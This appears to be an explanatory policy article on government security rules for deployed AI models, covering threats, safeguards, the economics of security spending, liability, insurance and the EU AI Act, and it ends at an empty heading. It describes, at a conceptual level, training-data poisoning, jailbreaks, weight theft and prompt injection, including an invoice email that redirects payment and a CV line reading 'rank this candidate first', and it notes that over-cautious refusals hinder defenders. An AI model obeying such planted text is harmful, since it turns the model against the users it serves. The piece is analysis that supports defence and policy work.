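# Government security requirements for deployed AI models and the effects of weakening them

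## What is a security requirement for an AI model?

A security requirement for an AI model is a government rule that requires a company to protect the model from attack, theft or tampering, or to stop people from misusing it. The rules on misuse mainly concern hacking, weapons and abuse. Security requirements date from the 2020s, when general-purpose models, which can write text and computer code on almost any subject, became capable enough for governments to worry about attacks on them and misuse of them.

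A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker's controls. A model is deployed once people or programs outside the team that built it can use it, whether through an app, through a programming interface (a channel by which other software sends requests) or by downloading the file. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and most of the argument over security rules is about them.

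### Where the threats enter

Take an office worker who asks an AI assistant to read a supplier's email, check the invoice and prepare the payment.

The first weak point is training, before the model receives any request. Developers collect training text from all over the web, and an attacker can poison the model by planting text that makes it misbehave when it later encounters a chosen phrase. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that as few as 250 planted documents can be enough. Firms that build on another company's model also inherit anything hidden in it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, explains that such a hidden trigger can survive further training.

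The worker then logs in and types the request. Other customers do the same, and some of them mean harm. A fraudster can ask for a polite letter about an overdue bill and send it to a thousand strangers. This is misuse by a paying customer. No defence failed, and the model did what it does for every customer. If the safeguards (the measures that stop or detect misuse) catch a request, the customer may try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block.

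The supplier's email creates a different threat, called prompt injection. The assistant receives the developer's standing instructions, the worker's request and the email as one stream of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses to this design. Somebody who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can hide an instruction in the invoice that makes the assistant send the money to the wrong account. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

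A model runs on servers that hold its weights, and an intruder or disloyal employee who copies the weights file has the whole model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, reports no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. A customer who collects enough of a model's answers can also learn about its internal structure or train a cheaper imitation, so developers also worry about copying through ordinary use.

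### Protecting the model and protecting other people

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups. Three are familiar from older computer security: cutting off a service, making it give wrong results, and getting at private information, which includes the model's weights. The fourth, added for generative AI, is "misuse enablement", meaning that the attacker gets around limits the owner has put on the system's use. Laws reflect the same division, aiming both to protect the model, its owner and its honest users from attackers and to protect everybody else from the model's users.

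Official texts often treat protecting AI systems from attack and preventing their misuse as one aim. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts both attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse as incidents. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The two aims overlap, since a jailbreak is both an attack on the model's controls and the first step of a misuse, and a thief who steals weights can misuse them freely. But a model can pass a test for one aim and fail a test for the other.

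A law that requires only a "secure" model leaves it unclear whether the developer must prevent theft of the weights, misuse by users, or hijacking through text the model reads. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini 3.1 Pro private, so an outsider cannot simply copy the model, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found it open to numerous universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of harmful requests. A hospital assistant might refuse every request for malware or poisons, however cleverly worded, yet send patient records to a stranger because of a hidden line in a referral letter. A good jailbreak score also doesn't show whether a foreign spy agency could copy the weights.

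### The main safeguards and their limits

Developers stack several safeguards because each fails in some cases, an approach that engineers call defence in depth.

The oldest layer of protection is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model, after its main training, to decline harmful requests. This suppresses dangerous abilities without deleting them. A jailbreak can bring them out again, and so can more training by anyone able to alter the weights.

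Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the harmful ones. This is difficult because harmful and harmless requests look alike. For example, a company searching its own software for vulnerabilities asks much the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company handled this for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking ability. The classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

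Some jailbreaks only reach that margin, while others unlock a specific dangerous behaviour (narrow harmful jailbreaks) or a whole class of them (universal jailbreaks). Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to every jailbreak. If so, a law requiring a model that nobody can jailbreak would amount to a ban, and a workable rule has to state how serious a jailbreak must be before the developer has to act. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed measure of severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others had begun to draft one with four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic has an interest in where the thresholds are set, because it had judged the jailbreaks then known for its own model to be minor.

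In account monitoring, the developer searches records of past use for patterns that no single request shows, such as fifty innocent-looking questions that add up to a plan for a break-in. The developer then closes the account, but the customer already has the answers. Monitoring by one company also misses people who spread their work over several companies' models.

Identity checks and staged access limit who can use a model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic first released it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. An identity check can establish who a customer is, but not what the customer will do next or whether a thief is using the customer's password. It may also not be detailed enough to carry out a legal order. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to shut out foreign nationals, the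 company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Security of the weights means protecting the file that contains them, with hardened machines, limits on which employees can access it, and secure buildings. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to keeping out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, while others have made no public commitment. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, which in practice are states. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing the hardware supply would probably take years, and companies lack governments' classified intelligence on threats. Even perfect protection of the file would not stop someone with a paid account from using the model for fraud.

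None of these layers deals well with prompt injection, where the harmful text is inside material that an honest user wants the model to read. Developers have made progress, but skilled attackers in tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

### When the weights are public

Most safeguards run outside the model, on machines the developer controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get these safeguards. There is no classifier unless the new operator installs one, and the developer has no account to check or records to search. The model's trained refusals are included in the download, but a user can remove them by training the model on harmful examples. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

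Developers also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it or recall existing copies. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

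Work done before release still helps. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found this ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful ability. It remains uncertain how well such methods hold up against real attackers.

Open weights have large benefits too. Researchers can examine them, developers can adapt them to languages that big companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Lawmakers can easily write a duty to monitor accounts for a closed model, but that duty has no meaning for a downloaded one. Exempting open models altogether, however, would make safeguards on closed models less effective. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that two leading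 open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. On that measure, safeguards that apply only to closed models keep a given level of hacking skill out of general reach for only those few months.

### The legal forms

A government that wants developers to test their models for hacking ability before release can put that duty into any of six forms. The form determines who can enforce the duty and how long it is likely to last. The speeds below are typical but vary between countries.

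| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator, prosecutors or private plaintiffs, through fines, orders and courts | The legislature; in some countries a court | Months to years |
| Executive order | The president, over federal agencies; over companies only where a statute already gives an agency the power | The same president or the next one; a court | A day, by signature |
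| Licence condition | The licensing agency, by refusing or withdrawing permission | The agency or its minister; a court | Days to months |
| Purchasing clause | The agency that buys, by withholding payment or ending the contract | The agency, or the office that writes its purchasing rules | At once for new contracts; by amendment for old ones |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or a contract refers to it | The body that wrote it | Days for guidance; months or years for a formal standard |
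| Voluntary commitment | The company itself; sometimes a consumer-protection agency, if the promise misled the public | The company | A day |

Statutes are slow to undo, partly because legislation takes a long time to make. In October 2026 the British government said it would explore adding protections against AI risks to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) leaves the details to be worked out with members of parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to implement the protections.

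An executive order can come much faster, but it affects companies only indirectly. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 on AI innovation and security set up a clearinghouse in which federal agencies share information on software flaws, and Anthropic promised to take part. An agency can also act quickly once a statute has given it the power, as it has with export control, a form of licensing. The export control order that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 took effect the day it was issued, and the government lifted it 18 days later.

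Purchasing clauses bind only companies that want to sell to the state, but they can still require real tests. For example, NIST lists an agreement under which its AI center helps the General Services Administration, the US government's central buyer, evaluate models during procurement.

Standards and guidance supply most of the technical detail but are not binding on their own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) exceeds its instructions. One is to notify the government. Such guidance becomes binding when a legislature writes it into a statute or a buyer writes it into a contract.

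Governments can obtain voluntary commitments faster than other kinds of requirement, but companies can also drop them more easily. In September 2026, leading AI companies joined a safety pact at Trump's request. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### CAISI and UK AISI

Much of what governments know about these models comes from two small public bodies, and neither has the powers of a regulator.

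The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a new list of tasks. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, these include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and helping industry write voluntary standards. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

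Its position is weak. ABC News reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political pressure on its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it money and influence. Members of Congress had asked since August why it no longer published reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It still publishes guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from late November, invites comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

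The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it tests leading models before and after release. Sandle, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, quoted AI minister Kanishka Narayan as saying that the institute sees almost every Western frontier model before the public does. The companies give it this access under voluntary agreements.

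The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, considers this dependence a gap. It wants a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain has no such regulator, but Narayan told Reuters three weeks later that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system were no longer enough.

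## Why require security at all, and what is the case for lighter rules?

The main argument for security requirements is that a developer counts only its own losses when it sets its security budget, and so spends too little. It pays the full cost of better security, but much of the benefit goes to others. If thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer may lose customers and face lawsuits, but the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

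Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim but not the developer's finances. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

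In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, expects market pressure to help mainly with accidents that hurt a product's buyers, rather than accidents that hurt other people. A business whose assistant leaks its records through prompt injection can switch suppliers, but the targets of a fraud campaign run on the same assistant don't have that option. The economic case is therefore stronger for rules against misuse and theft than for rules that protect paying customers.

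Trout adds other reasons for underspending. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results. A single disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the firm that caused it would bear only part of that loss too. Founders of young companies are also often overconfident. Another pressure is the race to be first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three parts of a laboratory's decision to race: how heavily it discounts the future, the hazard it imposes on everybody else, and the contest for the prize. A security requirement can reduce the hazard but does not remove the prize.

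### The Gordon-Loeb model

A widely used way to calculate a security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Take an asset such as a weights file, and suppose that an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm adds no protection. Spending an amount z lowers that probability to

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)

The number α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Every extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no budget brings the risk to zero. If a successful attack costs L, the firm's total expected cost is its spending plus the remaining risk times the loss, or z + S(z)L. The firm should stop at the point where one more dollar of security would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. Solving for that point gives the best budget:

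z* = (√(vLα) − 1) / α

When vLα is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. This result uses the simplest of the curves that Gordon and Loeb studied. Their L also accounts for the chance that nobody attacks, but in the example below an attack is certain.

The numbers in this example are invented. An attack on an unprotected model succeeds half the time (v = 0.5), and α is 1 per $1 million. A breach costs society $200 million, including $20 million for the developer. If the developer counts only its own loss, vLα is 10, and the square root of that is about 3.16, so it spends about $2.2 million on security and leaves a risk of 15.8%. If it counted the full $200 million, the square root would be 10, and it would spend $9 million and leave a risk of 5%.

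| Rule | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million | 15.8% | $5.3 million | $33.8 million |
| At least $5 million | $5 million | 8.3% | $6.7 million | $21.7 million |
| At least $9 million | $9 million | 5% | $10 million | $19 million |

Suppose a government lowers the $9 million security spending floor to $5 million. This saves the developer $3.3 million but leaves society $2.7 million worse off on balance. Abolishing the remaining floor saves the developer only another $1.3 million and costs society a further $12.1 million. The first few million dollars of security provide most of the benefit, so trimming a strict rule can cost society much less than abolishing it. Abolishing the rule has no effect if the developer would have spent as much anyway, for instance because large customers insist on it.

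A required minimum can also be too high. In this example, a rule requiring about $30.6 million in security spending would cost society as much as having no rule, and a higher requirement would cost more. With this curve, the best budget never exceeds a quarter of the loss expected without protection. Gordon and Loeb put the limit at 37% for the two broad families of curves they examined.

### Where the model fails

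Gordon and Loeb assume that the probability of an attack is fixed, whatever the firm does. Real attackers look for the weakest target and try harder when the prize is larger. Economists who model attackers as responding to defences generally arrive at much larger security budgets.

Nobody knows α for a frontier model either. If a dollar bought a tenth as much protection as in the example, the developer would spend nothing and society's best budget would be $21.6 million. If a dollar bought ten times as much, society's best budget would be only $3.1 million, and the $9 million rule would barely help, reducing the total cost from $10.9 million to $10.1 million. A legislator who sets a minimum level of spending is guessing at α. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities in their formula.

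The formula also assumes that spending on security improves security. Suppose the developer meets the $9 million rule by spending $6.8 million on reports that don't stop any attacks, and keeps its spending on actual protection at $2.2 million. Society's total cost is then $40.6 million, which is higher than it would be with no rule.

In the second family of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that the best budget for them is zero, and the money is better spent on moderately vulnerable ones. The trained refusals of an open-weight model may be such a case, because users can strip them out. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. Their formula therefore probably gives too small a budget for preventing the worst misuse of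 a frontier model.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a curve of the same mathematical form to AI. In its model, one developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot, and those firms pay when the chatbot misbehaves. The developer can charge more for a safer model, but it bargains with each customer separately and collects only part of the value it creates. It may therefore invest too little in safety even when its customers would together be willing to pay for more. The customers, competing with each other, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

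In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, and it raises investment if it is set above the level the market would provide. A very strict standard cuts profits, slows adoption and can drive the developer out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement and cover only everyday errors, so they support moderate minimum standards for ordinary failures but don't settle what to do about rare disasters.

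### When one firm's security depends on another's

In the argument so far, each firm's risk has depended on its own spending. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study firms that can pass risks to each other. Their main example is airline baggage, where a bomb may arrive in a suitcase transferred from another airline.

In their two-firm case, protection costs 185 and a disaster costs 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a disaster that starts on its own premises. Protection removes that risk, but not the 10% chance of a disaster that comes from the other firm if that firm is unprotected. The expected cost to each firm is as follows:

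| | The other firm buys protection | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm buys protection | 185 | 285 |
| This firm does not | 200 | 280 |

If the other firm buys protection, this firm should buy it too, because its costs would be 185 rather than 200. If the other firm doesn't, this firm shouldn't either, because protection would raise its costs from 280 to 285. Both firms may therefore go unprotected at a cost of 280 each, and neither can lower its costs by buying protection alone. A rule that led both to buy protection would make them better off, at 185 each. A fine of just over 5 on any unprotected firm would be enough, since protection would then be worthwhile whatever the other firm did. An industry association could have the same effect by refusing to deal with unprotected members.

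The problem is harder in computer networks because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one aircraft. Kunreuther and Heal show that as the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting your own machine shrinks towards zero.

AI developers share cloud providers, software libraries and data suppliers, so an intrusion at one company can spread to another. Developers also depend on each other to prevent misuse. If one developer blocks requests for malware and a rival with an equally capable model does not, the attacker moves to the rival, so the first developer loses a customer and the public gains little. A rule solves this problem if it covers both developers rather than just one.

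### What buyers cannot see

A business choosing between two AI models can compare their prices and speed in an afternoon, but it can't tell whether an intruder has copied the weights or how many hours a skilled attacker would need to find a jailbreak. Buyers won't pay extra for a quality they can't observe, so a developer that spends more on security has trouble recovering the money.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how even insurers who sell cover against hacking struggle to assess their customers' security. The insurers send long questionnaires, which often miss how a company has set up its encryption or login checks. Most then base the premium on the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often pays no less than before.

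Buyers can learn something about a model's security from public jailbreak tests, but outsiders cannot test a developer's protection against theft without the developer's cooperation. This is an argument for requiring outside testing or disclosure. Buyers can then reward good security, and the government doesn't have to guess how much each developer should spend on it.

### Rules that age

The Trump administration began in 2025 with the opposite priority. In January it issued an order revoking the previous administration's AI policies, and in July it released an action plan against "red tape and onerous regulation", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a guide by the law firm McDermott. Critics of strict rules make several separate arguments, some of which are much stronger against one kind of rule than another.

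One argument for lighter rules is that the technology changes faster than the law. A legislature may need two years to pass a statute, during which developers release several generations of models. A law that requires a particular defence can force companies to keep paying for it after attackers have learned to beat it, and a law that sets a threshold can end up covering the wrong models. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that applies only to models above a certain development cost, which would miss a cheaper model that is just as capable. Trout calls AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough to regulate a technology well early on, and by the time they do, it is too widespread to change easily. He argues that insurers and other market actors can adjust their demands as evidence comes in.

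This objection is strong against detailed technical rules but much weaker against a rule that sets a required outcome and leaves the method open. Kunreuther and Heal describe regulation in which each firm writes its own plan for meeting a standard and private inspectors check it. Trump's order of June 2026 uses a flexible threshold. Security agencies develop and maintain a classified test of hacking ability, and the result determines which models count as covered frontier models. The agencies can change the test without a new order. However, flexibility makes companies less sure what the rule requires and gives officials more discretion to be lenient with a favoured firm.

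Incident-reporting requirements become outdated even more slowly, and delaying them can prolong ignorance about which defences work. American organisations have historically not had to report most hacking incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute two decades of such ignorance partly to regulators' belief that private companies, led by insurers, would collect the data.

### Compliance and large firms

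Security rules often carry fixed costs, such as a compliance team, outside tests and secure facilities. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and half from a start-up that earns $10 million. Large developers could welcome such a rule because it keeps out competitors.

Lee and colleagues report that in October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic has continued to ask for rules. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI.

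That request fits Sacks's theory and the theory of interdependent security equally well. A developer that wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, and its motive doesn't settle whether the rule would reduce harm. Lawmakers can also limit the damage to small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on reporting AI risks and safeguards, applies to large AI companies. But a small company can release a very capable model, which a rule that exempts small firms would miss. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that model, but it would also bring some small firms under the rule.

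### Refusals that hinder defenders

People who are trying to stop hackers run into the same safeguards as hackers do, because their requests look like an attacker's. A hospital technician who follows the rules is refused, while an attacker can turn to an open-weight model or a stolen account. A rule that punishes developers for harmful answers but not for unhelpful ones will lead them to build models that refuse too often.

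Delay matters more as attacks speed up. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, said in May 2026 that intruders used to need days to get from a break-in to a company's most valuable data. With AI, he said, "that time frame has shrunk down to minutes". Governments can also hinder defenders directly. Lee and colleagues report that on April 30, 2026, the Trump administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected defenders its Mythos model.

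Developers can give defenders access to capable models without giving everyone the same access, by checking who a customer is and lifting some restrictions for security staff. The June 2026 order takes this approach, telling agencies to widen access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them may still lose access, which is a real drawback of rules on misuse. Rules that make developers guard their weights more closely don't restrict defenders in this way.

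### Losing ground to rivals

If one country slows its developers and another doesn't, the second may end up with the best models and the economic and military advantages that go with them. Those models would then also have been built under weaker rules. In May 2026, Trump cited competition with China as a reason for dropping a draft order on voluntary model-sharing, saying it "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China".

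This argument is serious because the lead is small. The two open-weight models that the British institute tested, both Chinese, were only four to seven months behind. A compulsory test that delayed each release by 30 days would cut that lead by between a seventh and a quarter.

But the argument for lighter rules applies only to rules that cause delay. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without having to develop it, so a rule that prevents theft protects the lead over that rival. Many security tests need not delay a release, because a company can run them while it is still preparing the model.

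The race to develop AI weakens the case for relying on companies' own judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds on earlier economic work in which the value of arriving first reduces the incentive to be careful. It discusses a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two competitors to agree on a slower pace. Testing that both sides can trust would help them agree. Lee and colleagues also see a danger in waiting, because AI systems may become "too indispensable to constrain in any meaningful way".

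Trump signed a voluntary order on June 2, less than two weeks after dropping the draft. McDermott interprets the order as increasing the government's involvement in security while keeping the administration's language against regulation.

### Liability instead of rules

The most developed alternative to a security rule is to let victims sue. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay the full $200 million would choose the $9 million budget without being required to. No official would need to know α, and the people who know the system best would make the decision. If a cheaper defence appeared, the developer could switch to it immediately. One contributor to the blog of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wants liability to be "the centerpiece of our AI governance regime".

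The same contributor points out that liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes but doesn't reward research that makes everybody's models safer, because competitors can use the results for free.

Victims also have to win their cases. Software companies disclaim liability in their user contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts threw out such disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but that they still hold for software. A victim who never signed the contract is not bound by it, but must still show what caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write the attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Kunreuther and Heal recall that after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, experts needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it had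 come from.

A company also can't pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example had only $60 million to lose, it would treat the $200 million loss as a $60 million one and spend about $4.5 million instead of $9 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout finds little sign of this problem among the largest AI developers, given their enormous assets, but more reason to worry about smaller ones.

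Legislators have been moving away from liability. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have relied on liability more than its successor, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, described SB 53 as "more focused on transparency". According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. In the worked example, adding $1 million to the developer's loss would raise its security budget by less than $80,000. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

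Liability and rules can also work together. McDermott warns developers that the voluntary framework in the June 2026 order could become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects from a reasonable company. Victims could then more easily prove negligence against a developer that ignored the framework.

### Insurance instead of rules

Liability gives companies a reason to buy insurance, and insurers have a reason to prevent the losses they cover. An insurer can inspect developers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover the worst and pay for safety research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia as its model. It credits the city's escape from its fire crisis to "insurance that rewarded safer building practices and punished reckless ones", rather than to regulation. All three authors have ties to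 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

Insurance also creates moral hazard: a company that knows others will pay for its accidents has less reason to avoid them. In his longer article, Trout asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. He finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where ordinary market pressure is weakest. Yet existing policies cover these losses least, and standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion.

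Schwarcz and Wolff are much more doubtful because of the record of cyber insurance. Insurers had little data, since most victims kept quiet about attacks. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many premiums. They could not tell which defences worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an incident sometimes preferred not to have the findings written down. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI customers limit their legal exposure, perhaps by demanding symbolic safeguards, without making the systems much safer.

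Insurers have had some success in improving security. Tech Policy Press credits worried insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, a login check that asks for more than a password, normal business practice. That measure was cheap, well understood and easy for an insurer to name in a policy. Developers have no equivalent yet for stopping jailbreaks or prompt injection. A second contributor to the Institute for Law & AI blog, who also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes many start-ups competing to price AI risk, but leaves open whether their checks will become a formality.

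In 2026 many established insurers were backing away from covering AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up the AI insurance market. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

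Kunreuther and Heal conclude that when one firm's security depends on another's, insurance and liability will not necessarily produce an efficient result, even if insurers are willing to offer coverage. In their two-firm example, protection costs 185, but an insurer that covers only one firm would cut its premium by at most 180 for buying protection while the other firm stays unprotected, so the firm would not buy it. A single insurer that covered both firms could require both to protect themselves.

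Trout proposes a similar design but argues for it differently. One specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the few major developers, would cover the catastrophic risks that their other policies exclude. He doubts that such an insurer would form by default, so he wants the law to make the cover compulsory. Developers could not meet this requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries. Insurance would supplement government requirements rather than replace them, with the state imposing the duty and the insurer working out most of the details.

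## What does the European Union require?

The European Union's AI Act imposes security duties on AI and leaves most of the technical detail to standards and a code of practice. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It applies to companies that offer their AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 15 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-screening tool on one of those models, the tool has to meet Article 15 and the model's developer has to meet Article 55.

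### High-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, however simple its technology. Systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help to run a power grid can qualify. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are.

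Robustness mostly concerns unintended failures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses one common cause, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A tool trained on X-rays from one hospital's machines may do worse on X-rays from another's. The Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must also stop the system's biased outputs from distorting what it learns next.

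For cybersecurity, a high-risk system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components from other suppliers, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model. The general duty also seems to cover prompt injection, which the list does not name. For example, a job applicant who hides the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV is an outsider trying to change the system's output.

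Article 15 does much less to prevent misuse, because it protects the system from "unauthorised third parties" and a paying customer with bad intentions is an authorised user. It also sets no numerical requirements. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a draft standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, *prEN 18282*, repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word. None of this binds developers yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

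### Which models count as a systemic risk

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications.

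A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

operations, which is just below the threshold. Doubling the number of weights takes it to 1.8 × 10^25, well above. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, which is the main attraction of a compute threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. It can try to show that the model is an exception.

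Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same hacking ability from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results, number of users and access to tools. It must also update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, although the consolidated law of July 2026 still had the original figure.

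The Act spares free and open-source models some of its paperwork, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains that open-weight models in this class get no exemption.

### The four duties in Article 55

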